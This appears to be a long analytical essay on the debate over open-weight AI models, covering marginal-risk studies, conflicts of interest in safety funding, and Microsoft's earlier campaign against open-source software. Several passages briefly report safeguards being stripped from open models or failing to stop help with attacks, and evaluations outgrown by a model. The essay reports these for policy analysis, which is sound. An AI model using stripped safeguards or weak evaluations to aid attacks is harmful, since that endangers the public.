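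In 2023, Elizabeth Seger and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI argued that some future models would be too dangerous to open-source, at least at first, and proposed other ways to share them. Seger has since moved to Demos, a British think tank. Also in 2023, the biologist Kevin Esvelt's group at MIT asked volunteers to pose as attackers and try to learn how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. An open model with its safeguards removed gave some of them nearly all the key information. The group concluded that publishing the weights of more capable future models would spread the ability to acquire pandemic viruses, however good the original safeguards. This goes further than Seger's argument because it supports keeping such weights private permanently. Esvelt also co-founded SecureBio, a non-profit whose tests AI developers use, so his work isn't entirely separate from the industry.

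Analysts at two foreign-policy think tanks, both of which take some corporate money, focus mainly on how models are tested. Chatham House wants Britain to rely on AISI's tests rather than copy any American ban on Chinese models, which would hurt British startups most. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, warns that if an open model passes a badly designed test, it will spread worldwide. It also cites a Reuters report that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, possibly by stopping public release. Beijing has no reason to protect Anthropic's sales, but it may want to keep a valuable technology from its rivals, so its interest in restrictions isn't good evidence that open weights are dangerous.

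Other proposals are similarly moderate. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) would let developers release more as they show that a model is safe. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks for research into making models "unlearn" dangerous capabilities and into tracing harmful copies, partly because prevention is unreliable once the weights are public.

### Sceptics with little to gain

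*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known academic challenge to restrictions. Sayash Kapoor was at Princeton and Rishi Bommasani at Stanford, and most of their 23 co-authors worked for universities or non-profits. However, four worked for Meta, Hugging Face, Microsoft's GitHub and Mozilla's AI company. Another, Stanford's Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, which earns money by hosting open models. The paper therefore needs the same scrutiny as AISI's work, though its main contribution is a method that readers can check.

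University researchers have a professional interest in open models, because they need weights to study how a model works. Kapoor and colleagues add that closed developers regularly retire old models, which makes it impossible to repeat an experiment. They also say that safety filters can interfere with research, such as simulations of online behavior that include abuse. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) advises social scientists to start with small, open models. These researchers would lose a lot under a permanent ban that covered small models, but much less under a six-month delay that applied only to the largest new models.

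Max von Thun directs the European branch of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, he says that many views about AI safety are "very genuinely held" but warns against letting the companies form a "safety cartel". Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, finds the timing of American calls for a slowdown "very suspicious" and thinks the companies have both safety and commercial concerns.

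Von Thun doesn't oppose regulation. He points to the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful models to test them, secure them and report serious incidents. He also wants competition rules that make it easier for customers to switch providers. His disagreement with AISI or Bengio is therefore mostly about who should set the standard.

According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, found in 2024 that the evidence didn't yet justify restricting open weights. The agency recommended that the government learn to monitor the risks and prepare to act as models improved.

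### How the marginal-risk framework works

Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing marginal risk, the extra risk that an open release adds, and apply them to several kinds of misuse. One example is an attacker who uses a model to find security flaws in software automatically.

1. **Identify the threat.** The analyst says who the attackers are, what resources they have and what they would do. Here they could be individual hackers, small groups or governments.
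2. **Measure the existing risk.** Attackers already had free tools for breaking into systems, and programs called fuzzers that feed software unexpected input until something breaks.
3. **List the existing defences.** Companies run the same tools on their own software, use several layers of protection and pay outsiders to report flaws.
4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models this way. A closed model wouldn't necessarily stop them either, because its developer can't easily tell an attacker looking for flaws from a defender doing the same.
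5. **Ask how easily defences could improve.** Defenders can use AI too. Google had already added language models to its malware scanner.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** The authors assumed that defenders would keep having better access to the best tools and would invest in using them.

They concluded that the marginal risk was low in this case. They reached the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images of real people. Open image models could be adapted to depict a particular person, and many could run on a phone or laptop. People had already used them to harm others, and the researchers saw no easy defence. So the framework doesn't always favour open release.

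Kapoor and colleagues also used the six steps to review seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete, including those by Seger's and Esvelt's groups. Neither of those two studies had established how much risk existed without open models or how much open models added. The information that volunteers got from the model in Esvelt's study was also on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies in which language models didn't significantly improve access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with internet access alone. One of those studies came from OpenAI, so sceptics of restrictions also rely on company evidence.

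They cautioned that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong. For most kinds of misuse, they found that nobody had measured the added risk properly, not that the risk was small. They also acknowledged that the framework doesn't weigh benefits against risks and can't account for dangers nobody has thought of.

Their sixth step deserves more attention than it usually gets. One assumption behind the low estimate for hacking is that defenders have better tools than attackers, and supporters of the time-window argument want to preserve that advantage. If everyone got a new hacking ability on the same day, that assumption would be in doubt.

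### Later work on marginal risk

The idea spread quickly. By January 2025, the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a "high-level consensus" that people should judge openness by its marginal risk.

The 2026 edition adds the objection that small increases in risk can accumulate. Suppose each new open model raises the risk of a serious attack by 5% compared with the open models already available. Each release looks acceptable by itself, but after ten the risk is 63% higher than at the start. An analyst who always compares a new model with the previous one would never see a good reason to stop.

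How much Kimi K3 adds to what hackers can do depends on which models it is compared with. UK AISI and CAISI found it well behind the newest American models at hacking, so it seems to add little to what those models can do. But for a criminal whom closed developers would refuse or ban, the best open model is the more relevant comparison, and K3 did add something by that standard. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it beat the open-weight GLM-5.2 and that its safeguards didn't stop it from helping to develop attacks.

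Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, consider together where people will use a model, who might misuse it, what it can do and how well society could cope. They think developers should set stricter limits for open models because nobody can monitor or restrict them after release. Z.ai co-wrote the framework, so the framework isn't independent, but Z.ai publishes its models' weights and has no obvious commercial reason to want stricter limits on them. Two other judgments suit Z.ai better. The framework says that misuse of the largest open models is mainly a risk from well-resourced attackers, because the models are expensive to run and adapt. It also leaves out the risk of losing control of AI, citing a lack of substantial evidence that open release increases that risk.

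None of this work has produced a general estimate of the added risk. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is still unclear how much risk open models will add compared with closed ones.

### What surveys can tell us

Recent surveys include very little about open weights. The largest survey of researchers, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), analysed answers from 4,260 people who had published AI papers. They answered in June and July 2024, before the release of DeepSeek's R1 or any of the models in the current dispute. When asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 10.6% named malicious use, the most common answer, while 3.9% named the concentration of power and only about 3% existential risk. People who favour caution worry mainly about misuse, and concentrated power is a central worry of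 their critics. But a researcher can fear misuse without thinking that closed models would prevent it. The sample was under 5% of the people invited and may not be typical.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites a poll with a more relevant question. YouCongress asked AI experts whether to "ban future open-source AI models" that people could use to create weapons of mass destruction, and the experts were split. The question covers only dangerous models, but people mainly disagree about whether the models are dangerous. Someone could answer yes and still want every current model to stay open.

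The American public wants to slow AI development without stopping it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from September. More people wanted the government to restrict AI than to promote it. The survey wasn't about open weights, and someone who wants slower development could easily distrust OpenAI more than a free model.

The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN reported much stronger opinions from an online poll in July. According to Dainik Hawk's *सीजीटीएन सर्वेक्षण*, 90.1% of respondents thought talk of a Chinese AI threat was really about keeping American control of the industry. The Chinese government has an obvious interest in that answer, so its broadcaster's poll fails the funder check as clearly as a poll by OpenAI would.

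### What remains without the companies' testimony

The first two premises of the time-window argument are that dangerous capabilities appear first in closed models and that open models later match them. For hacking, both premises are still almost fully supported, because AISI tests the models itself.

The claim that safeguards don't last on an open model also has independent support. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites researchers who removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for under $200. Kapoor and colleagues accept the claim, though they are sceptical about the evidence of added risk.

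There is much less independent evidence that defenders use the extra time well. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic or from firms it chose for early access to Mythos. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that the shorter lag leaves defenders less time to prepare. That is a reason to want more time, but it doesn't show how hospitals or water companies would use it.

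Setting aside evidence from AI companies also leaves less evidence of danger outside the laboratory. Bengio and colleagues rely on the companies' security analyses when they report that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks. They also report that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because they couldn't rule out from their own tests that a model would help novices with biological weapons. Without these sources, what remains is mainly official hacking tests, small experiments like Esvelt's and well-documented harm from fake sexual images. A delay would do little about the images, because the models that make them are already public.

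Independent experts disagree about whether the benefits of delay outweigh the harms, but they agree much more about testing. AISI, Bengio's report and Chatham House all support testing capable models, and von Thun supports a law that requires it, even though he worries about a safety cartel. The case for independent tests before release is therefore well supported even without Anthropic or OpenAI. The case for a short delay is weaker because it depends on how defenders use the time. A general ban on open weights has very little support in this group.

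## Do safety philanthropies serve particular AI companies?

Many of the non-profits that argue for caution about AI depend on the same few donors, and some of those donors bought shares in Anthropic. Critics conclude that Anthropic's investors are funding a campaign for rules that Anthropic could easily afford to follow and smaller competitors couldn't.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators desks and laptops in their offices. He named METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, as a suitable choice. In a Townhall column, Erick Erickson quotes David Sacks's reply that METR "is intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff", and claims that Anthropic's owners also fund the movement that wants to regulate it. Erickson says that Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, put the evidence together and wrote nearly all of the column. A chatbot can build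 a case for either side from the material a user gives it, so Claude's role does not make the column an admission by Anthropic.

The critics are right about most of the ties, but the ties alone don't show whether donors chose their grants in order to help Anthropic.

### Open Philanthropy, OpenAI and Anthropic

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, recommends grants to other organisations. Most of the money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

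In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) says it expected more benefit from the partnership than from the money. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work. The page also discloses that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. As an adviser to Open Philanthropy, Amodei also sat on a panel that reviewed applications for another non-profit's AI safety grants, years before he co-founded Anthropic.

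The ties are just as close today. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Karnofsky, now Daniela Amodei's husband, works at Anthropic. He led work on the February 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the company's commitment to pause.

On its 2017 grant page, Open Philanthropy also expressed some doubt about OpenAI's emphasis at its launch on distributing AI broadly. It thought that keeping some breakthroughs secure might prove important for preventing misuse. Moskovitz bought his Anthropic shares four years later, so they can't explain that doubt. Amodei's advice might explain it, although he and Open Philanthropy may have sought each other out because they already shared the worry.

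In August 2017, five months after the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy stopped publishing relationship disclosures by default and took most of the old ones off its website. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* says some of them had unnecessarily infringed the privacy of staff and grantees. Employees who investigate grants still have to tell Open Philanthropy about relatives, partners, close friends and former employers whose interests overlap with their work. Outsiders can't see these internal disclosures, so they can't check how Open Philanthropy handled later conflicts.

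### Who invested in Anthropic?

Erickson's column wrongly says that Moskovitz "led Anthropic's Series A", the company's first big funding round. Anthropic (2021) announced that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had led the $124 million round. Moskovitz was one of the other investors.

The mistake doesn't weaken the column's argument much, because Tallinn also funds AI safety work. The column describes the Survival and Flourishing Fund as the organisation that directs his giving, and METR lists that fund's recommendations among its funding sources. So the person who led Anthropic's first big funding round probably also funds a group that evaluates Anthropic's models.

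### Fellows and think tanks in Washington

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Summarising the report for Fortune, Lazzaro (2023) described an organisation tied to OpenAI and Anthropic that was "covertly wielding influence across Washington".

The fellows came from the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* explains that Horizon trains people with technical expertise, mostly in AI and biotechnology, and helps them get one- or two-year placements. Hosts have included Senate offices, the Defense Department, the RAND Corporation and the Brookings Institution. Open Philanthropy was Horizon's first funder.

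"Covertly" is too strong, at least today, because a list of the fellows is public. But readers of a senator's bill won't learn from it that a philanthropy paid one of the senator's advisers. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favourable assessment for donors, says that every fellow who has finished the programme has stayed in policy or public service. That is a success for Horizon, but it also means the donor's choice of people can influence government long after the grant ends.

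None of this shows what the fellows advised. Brookings has hosted Horizon fellows and also published one of the better defences of open-weight models, so hosting fellows evidently doesn't commit an institution to supporting restrictions. Evidence that a fellow drafted a restriction on open weights, or persuaded a senator not to oppose one, would be much more informative than a count of placements.

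Open Philanthropy also funded think tanks. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI models. One of its grantees, the Center for AI Safety, had just registered its first federal lobbyist. CNAS, which warned in 2026 about badly designed tests for open models, was also a grantee, so it has a tie to this network as well as to its corporate donors.

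The same money pays for some of the measurements in the dispute over open models. Epoch AI's *Support us* lists a grant of $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, on top of $8.5 million in April 2025 and several smaller sums. An organisation trying to raise Anthropic's value would probably want Epoch AI to report a longer lag than four months, because investors would take a short one as a sign that customers will soon have a cheaper alternative. But a short lag can also alarm officials, so the direction of the result isn't a perfect test of bias. It matters more that the government-run AISI got a similar result with its own hacking tests.

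### How independent is METR?

Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) traces METR to a team at the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano directed. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, joined to lead the team, which became a separate organisation in 2023. Several METR staff used to work for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

*ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* gives a good reason for hiring such people. AI companies increasingly rely on details of how they trained their models to argue that the models are safe. The people who understand those details could usually get a job at an AI company, so METR has to compete for them. But an evaluator who might want to work at Anthropic next year has a reason to avoid offending it, even if nobody at Anthropic has ever made a threat.

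Donations pay for nearly all of METR's work. It says it has never accepted money from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free computing on their models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have provided access.

In September, a long post on X by the Substack author Kevin Bass drew much wider attention to METR's funding. Bass argued that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help fund Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, and that both support METR, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*, which did not verify his claims. METR's public list of funders includes neither organization, but it ends with "many others", so it doesn't rule them out.

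The list does support a different version of the charge. It includes the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt. Tallinn and Eric Schmidt invested in Anthropic in 2021. If they have kept their shares, people who profit from Anthropic's success have helped fund its evaluator. METR's website gives no amounts, so outsiders can't tell how much of its budget comes from these two donors. Other donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and AISI, none of which is named as an investor in Anthropic's announcement of the 2021 round.

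Bass's critics and supporters have also argued about the size of METR's budget. METR announced $71 million in new commitments over six months. Protos doubles this to $142 million a year, which assumes donors will promise as much in the next six months. The annual figure also doesn't show how much METR spends, since a donor can commit money for several years at once.

METR's rule on donations from AI company employees has become stricter. Barnes once wrote that METR was open to such donations as long as they didn't come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding. It now refuses any donation made or directed by an employee of a frontier AI company. The change matters because Anthropic's staff are about to become very rich. Transformer quotes Karnofsky as saying they "could be a major source of donations" for the non-profits that might review the company. But the rule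 on METR's website mentions only employees, and somebody who left Anthropic last year with a lot of shares has much the same interest in its success.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. As far as its public statements show, METR meets the financial part of this standard. The operational part is harder for both METR and AISI because they can't test a closed model unless the developer gives them access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees now have such access and can publish without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions.

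METR also keeps some of its own affairs private. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy that cover its funding and its relationships with AI companies, as well as the companies' technical secrets. METR has good reasons to protect donors' privacy and keep unfinished negotiations confidential. But it asks the public to trust what it says about companies that keep secrets, and it would be easier to trust if it published the size of each large donation.

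### Do the donors' replies hold up?

Moskovitz and Tuna can point out that they were funding AI safety before there was any profit in it. In October 2017, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* recommended $3.75 million for the institute. Transformer now considers the institute and campaigners for a pause in AI development unlikely to get much of the money from Anthropic's shares. The $30 million for OpenAI was also a donation, and Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that the couple and their foundation own no stake in that company.

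This is a good answer to the claim that Moskovitz took up AI safety to make his Anthropic shares more valuable, but a weaker answer to the suspicion that the shares influence today's grants. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". But a funder could refuse for other reasons, such as believing that protests don't work. Someone could test her accusation by comparing how Coefficient Giving treated similar applicants before and after the 2021 investment.

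The couple also say they no longer own the shares. Tuna told Forbes that they had moved the stake, worth an estimated $500 million in November 2025, into a non-profit vehicle earlier that year. They wanted to put any large return into philanthropy and "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". Moskovitz has said he gets no personal benefit. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, said the shares had not gone to his organisation.

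The value of the stake is uncertain. Protos says Forbes later put it at no more than 0.8% of Anthropic, which would have been worth $7.7 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. But 0.8% matches the earlier estimate of $500 million only if Anthropic was worth about $62 billion in November 2025, and investors valued it at $380 billion three months later. The stake may therefore be much smaller than 0.8%.

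If Moskovitz and Tuna did move all their Anthropic shares, it is hard to accuse them of greed. However, the move gives their philanthropy a direct interest in Anthropic's share price, because a higher price means more money to give away. A grantmaker who sincerely wants to save lives could still hesitate to fund a campaign that might reduce future grants by a few billion dollars. The move also doesn't involve Tallinn's shares.

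Defenders of these groups say they criticise Anthropic and support laws that AI companies dislike. METR's review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report is a good example of such criticism. Anthropic had argued that its models posed very little risk of automating research, because Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily replace its entry-level researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* pointed out that most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy for the model, so the company was relying mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. METR (2026) published its original and updated reviews, with a list of the differences, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report accordingly.

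METR's criticism suggests that it doesn't approve whatever it is given. But the criticism did Anthropic little harm, since the company could revise the report and keep selling the model. METR's independence would be tested much more if it concluded that Anthropic should withdraw its best-selling product.

The Center for AI Safety is an Open Philanthropy grantee, and its political arm co-sponsored California's SB 1047 in 2024. Anthropic was resisting the bill and asking for weaker enforcement, so the group was promoting stricter duties than Anthropic wanted at the time. SB 1047 is a better test of whether safety groups serve Anthropic than a bill opposed only by OpenAI or Meta. Anthropic often supports rules that those two dislike, so a group backing a bill they oppose might still be helping Anthropic.

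The last reply is that opponents of regulation have richer backers. This is true of elections, where Leading the Future's planned budget is several times Anthropic's donation to the other side. It isn't clearly true of research and policy advice, where Open Philanthropy had spent more than twice Leading the Future's budget by 2023, though over many years. Erickson's column says Moskovitz has spent more than $1 billion on "AI safety advocacy". The total is plausible for AI safety as a whole, but "advocacy" is misleading, since much of the money pays for research such as Epoch AI's. In any case, Andreessen Horowitz's spending isn't evidence about whether Tallinn's grants are biased.

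### Influence without instructions

A donor can influence the advice officials get by choosing which research to fund, without telling anyone what to conclude. Suppose a foundation worried about biological weapons funds ten researchers who share that worry. An eleventh, who wanted to study whether a few AI companies will become too powerful, goes into another field. A few years later, officials have plenty of expert advice about biological weapons and very little about concentrated power, even though all ten researchers may be honest and careful and nobody has asked them to help Anthropic.

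In The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude*, Sarah Wolfolds, who studies non-profits at Cornell University, says they "tend to reorient their programs toward where the money is". The effect is probably strongest for groups with one dominant donor. A group that gets $22.7 million from a single funder can guess which projects would make its grant harder to renew.

Donors can also favour Anthropic because they find its arguments persuasive. Karnofsky has argued for getting companies to do "more and more risk-reducing things that don't slow them down". A grantmaker who agrees will probably prioritise audits and safety research over protests against new data centres. Anthropic benefits from that choice even if the grantmaker has never owned shares in the company.

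Funders can influence journalism in the same way. Coefficient Giving is the main funder of Transformer, whose reporting is an important source on the suspension of Fable. Transformer discloses this funding in its article on Anthropic's wealth, which also reports Elmore's accusation against Coefficient Giving. Readers can't see which stories an outlet decided not to pursue, but disclosure at least lets them look for gaps in its coverage.

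The sums are about to grow much larger. Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which Transformer valued at about $38 billion when the company was worth $380 billion. In October 2026, Anthropic also announced a Public Benefit Fund with 5% of its shares. The Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX, Anthropic plan to share wealth with the public* (2026) reports that, with earlier pledges, about a fifth of the company's stock will go to public benefit. That stock would be worth about $400 billion at the $2 trillion valuation investors have discussed.

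Anthropic says the new fund won't pay for lobbying or political donations, but it could still pay for research that lobbyists quote. Anthropic will wholly own the fund, which Wolfolds notes leaves the decisions with the company and makes transparency voluntary. If much of the money goes to AI safety, it will become very hard to find an expert in the field who hasn't been paid partly with money from Anthropic's success.

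### What would show coordinated lobbying?

Moskovitz and Tuna are open about wanting to influence policy. Tuna told Forbes that rules adopted after early accidents nearly ended the American nuclear industry, and that more thoughtful regulation before the accidents might have prevented this. Forbes also reports that the couple's grants support policy advocacy and lobbying. Critics still have to show that the donors, their grantees and Anthropic work together for Anthropic's benefit.

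Some observations would help to distinguish this from a group of people who simply agree.

| What to look at | If they simply agree | If they work together for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic weakens a safety promise | Grantees object | Grantees defend the change or say nothing |
| A grantee fights Anthropic over a bill | Its funding depends on the quality of its work | It loses its funding |
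| A rule would hurt Anthropic more than its rivals | Some grantees campaign for it | Grantees avoid the subject |
| Private messages and grant terms | Research plans and budgets | Agreed talking points, shared drafts of bills, grants tied to a position |

A person familiar with the matter told Matsakis in 2023 that two grantees, the think tanks CNAS and IAPS, were coordinating. Campaigners on the same side of an issue often coordinate, and Matsakis didn't report that an AI company took part.

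Erickson's column offers weaker evidence. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives". Erickson notes that Coxon had received a scholarship from Good Ventures, and that the first three accounts to spread his message belonged to people whose groups had received money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. But in a small field with few donors, almost any public event will involve several of their grantees. Coxon's warning was also unlikely to raise the value of Anthropic's shares, and it came weeks before the company had to tell investors that a backlash against AI could hurt its business.

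The event in the first row of the table has already happened. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, every group funded by Moskovitz or Tallinn had to decide whether to object. A systematic comparison of what those groups said before and after, along with the size of their grants, would show more about the donors' influence than another chart of marriages.

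## What became of security arguments against open-source software?

Defenders of open-weight models often compare them to open-source software, whose code anyone can read, change and share. Around 2000, Microsoft, whose Windows ran on most personal computers, told customers and governments that open-source software was risky. Such software now runs much of the internet. The comparison is fair about Microsoft's motives, but it is a much less reliable guide to what happens when somebody publishes a dangerous AI model.

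### What Microsoft thought in private

*Halloween Document I* (1998) is a confidential memo by Vinod Valloppillil, a Microsoft employee, on how to compete with open-source programs such as the Linux operating system and the Apache web server. Someone leaked it to Eric Raymond, a programmer and open-source advocate, who published it at Halloween with his hostile notes. Microsoft acknowledged the memo was authentic but called it an engineering study, not company policy.

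Valloppillil called open source "a direct, short-term revenue and platform threat". He considered fighting it with fear, uncertainty and doubt, the tactic Dean Ball described in 2026, but concluded that this wouldn't work. The usual way to frighten a software company's customers was to suggest that its product would soon be abandoned. Nobody could plausibly say this about Apache, because anyone could get the code and continue maintaining it. Valloppillil heard from one Apache customer who said he could assign a developer or two to do this indefinitely.

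Instead, for reasons unrelated to security, Valloppillil recommended changing the protocols, the shared rules that let programs from different companies communicate. The existing protocols were simple and public, so a customer could easily replace a Microsoft server with a free one. If Microsoft extended them and developed new ones, he wrote, it could "deny OSS [open-source software] projects entry into the market."

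Valloppillil was fairly complimentary about how open-source programmers handled security. When details of an attack called TearDrop appeared on the web, they had a working fix in less than 24 hours. But he thought the evidence for the quality of their code was mostly anecdotal.

A companion memo, *Halloween II* (Valloppillil and Cohen, 1998), examined Linux more closely. A commentary from the time, Info-Policy-Notes' *Halloween II*, quotes the memo's suggestion that Microsoft look into using patents and copyright against Linux. The series eventually grew to eleven documents, but only six are leaked Microsoft papers, according to Raymond's *The Halloween Documents*. The other five are his own commentary and satire, so they are poor evidence of what Microsoft thought.

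### The public campaign

Microsoft began publicly attacking open-source software in early 2001. Jim Allchin, a senior executive, called it "an intellectual-property destroyer", and Steve Ballmer, the chief executive, called Linux "a cancer". Tim O'Reilly's *The Strange Case of the Disappearing Open Source Vendors* describes these remarks as an attempt to undermine support for Linux in US government agencies. O'Reilly published books about open-source software, so he had a stake in the argument too.

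Allchin was complaining about property rights, not security. Linux uses the General Public License (GPL), which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code on the same terms. A company that makes money from secret code has reason to dislike that licence, however secure Linux is.

The security argument became more prominent in 2002. *Open-Source Fight Flares At Pentagon* (Krim, 2002) reported that Microsoft was pressing the US Defense Department to use less open-source software. A military source described a "barrage" of contacts over several months. Microsoft argued that open code was inherently less secure because criminals could search it for flaws. Its spokesman denied that the company had asked for a ban or focused on security flaws.

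John Stenbit, the department's chief information officer, told Krim that Microsoft had complained about the Pentagon paying for research to make free software more secure, which in effect subsidised Microsoft's competitors. Microsoft could reasonably object to a subsidy for its rivals, but if it had been worried mainly about insecure software in the armed forces, it would have welcomed the research.

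Independent experts disagreed about the security claim. Dorothy Denning of Georgetown University said she had never seen a systematic study showing that open source was more secure. Jonathan Shapiro of Johns Hopkins University replied that Microsoft was in a weak position to complain, because its own software was the largest and most consistent source of security flaws.

A week after Krim's article, the Alexis de Tocqueville Institution, a Washington think tank, went further in a press release. *Open Source Software May Offer Target for Terrorists* (2002) warned that terrorists might find government networks easier to disrupt if agencies switched to open source. The paper it advertised, Brown's *Opening the Open Source Debate* (2002), was mostly about other topics, and four of its eight chapter titles named the GPL. Bradner (2002), in *Fighting terrorism with obscurity?*, found that only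 a small part of the paper dealt with security, and that this part seemed to assume hiding flaws was better than fixing them.

Journalists disagreed about whether the paper discussed terrorism. Webster (2002), in *The Register*, reported that it never mentioned the subject, while Middleton (2002), in *'Libertarian' group attacks open source*, reported that it argued terrorists were more likely to compromise open-source software. They may have read different versions, since Middleton describes a 33-page paper and eWeek's *White Paper Attacks GPL* describes a 17-page one.

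Webster (2002) reported in *Wired* that a Microsoft spokesman confirmed the company had funded the institution. That doesn't show that Microsoft commissioned this paper. eWeek noted that the paper repeated many of Microsoft's arguments, but Microsoft might have given money to people who already agreed with it.

Microsoft's own research suggests that attacking open source didn't work very well. *Microsoft Memo* (Bekker, 2002) describes another leaked memo, which unnamed people familiar with it said was authentic. The leaked memo reported on a telephone survey that Microsoft had commissioned in six countries. Criticism of open source's licences, possible patent violations and lack of accountability had little effect, and some of it backfired. For example, interviewers told people that open-source and proprietary software cost about the same to own. Microsoft expected this to count against open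 source, but 49% of respondents said it made them more favourable. When asked for the best reason to support open source, 34% chose having an alternative to Microsoft.

Bekker doesn't give results for warnings about security, which may have worked better. Microsoft kept campaigning, and by 2004 it was running a marketing road show called "Get the Facts", according to Slashdot's *ESR's Halloween XI*. The post introduces Raymond's criticism of the show's arguments against Linux. Raymond also complains that Microsoft's marketing relied heavily on "independent" studies that it had paid for. He was one of the company's fiercest opponents, so his claims warrant as much caution as Microsoft's.

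### What the Pentagon's study found

The Defense Information Systems Agency, one of the offices Microsoft had contacted, had already asked for a study of the department's open-source software. The final version is *Use of Free and Open-Source Software* (2003) by MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government. MITRE spent two weeks emailing people in the department to ask which open-source programs they used and for what. It identified 115 programs and 251 examples of their use, including 44 in organisations involved in security.

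MITRE thought even these numbers were far too low. It had only nine examples of GCC, a program that turns code into working software, but believed the true number was hundreds or thousands of times higher.

MITRE then considered what would happen if the department banned open source. Some networks would lose OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Staff would lose tools such as Snort, which detects intrusions, and some of the analysis programs that attackers could still use. When a new kind of attack appeared, they would have to wait for a software company to respond, because they could no longer change the code themselves. MITRE concluded that a ban would severely damage the department's ability to defend itself.

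The study was good evidence against a ban, but much weaker evidence that open code was safer. MITRE counted uses, not flaws or successful attacks, and its comparison of security before and after a ban was only a rough estimate. MITRE even expected security to recover gradually after a ban, as companies fixed the flaws in the proprietary replacements. Most of the department's users had never looked at the source code, so they weren't checking it for flaws.

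MITRE also found that Microsoft's licence for its Mobile Internet Toolkit prohibited using the toolkit on the same platform as software under any of several open-source licences. No other licence in the survey was nearly as restrictive. The prohibition is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft's spokesman told Krim, that the company was trying to help open-source and proprietary software coexist.

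The Defense Department had no general ban on open-source software, but MITRE thought unclear rules and largely unfounded fears about mixing it with other software were discouraging people from using it.

### Does open code help attackers or defenders?

Publishing code makes its flaws easier to find, both for attackers and for the people who fix them. In 2002, Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* that under reasonable assumptions this helps both sides equally. He explained why in a later paper, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*.

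Suppose testers spend *t* hours searching a large program, and programmers fix each flaw as soon as a tester finds it. The most obvious flaws disappear first, so finding the next one gets harder. Anderson showed that after long testing, the rate at which further searching uncovers flaws is roughly:

*K / t*

*K* is a constant that depends on the quality of the original code. Twice as much testing halves the rate.

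Now suppose the company hides its source code, which makes every flaw λ times harder to find. An attacker works λ times more slowly, which divides the rate by λ. But if the testers couldn't see the code either, their *t* hours were worth only *t*/λ hours of testing with the code open. That leaves more flaws in the program and multiplies the rate by λ. The two effects cancel out:

*(1/λ) × K / (t/λ) = K / t*

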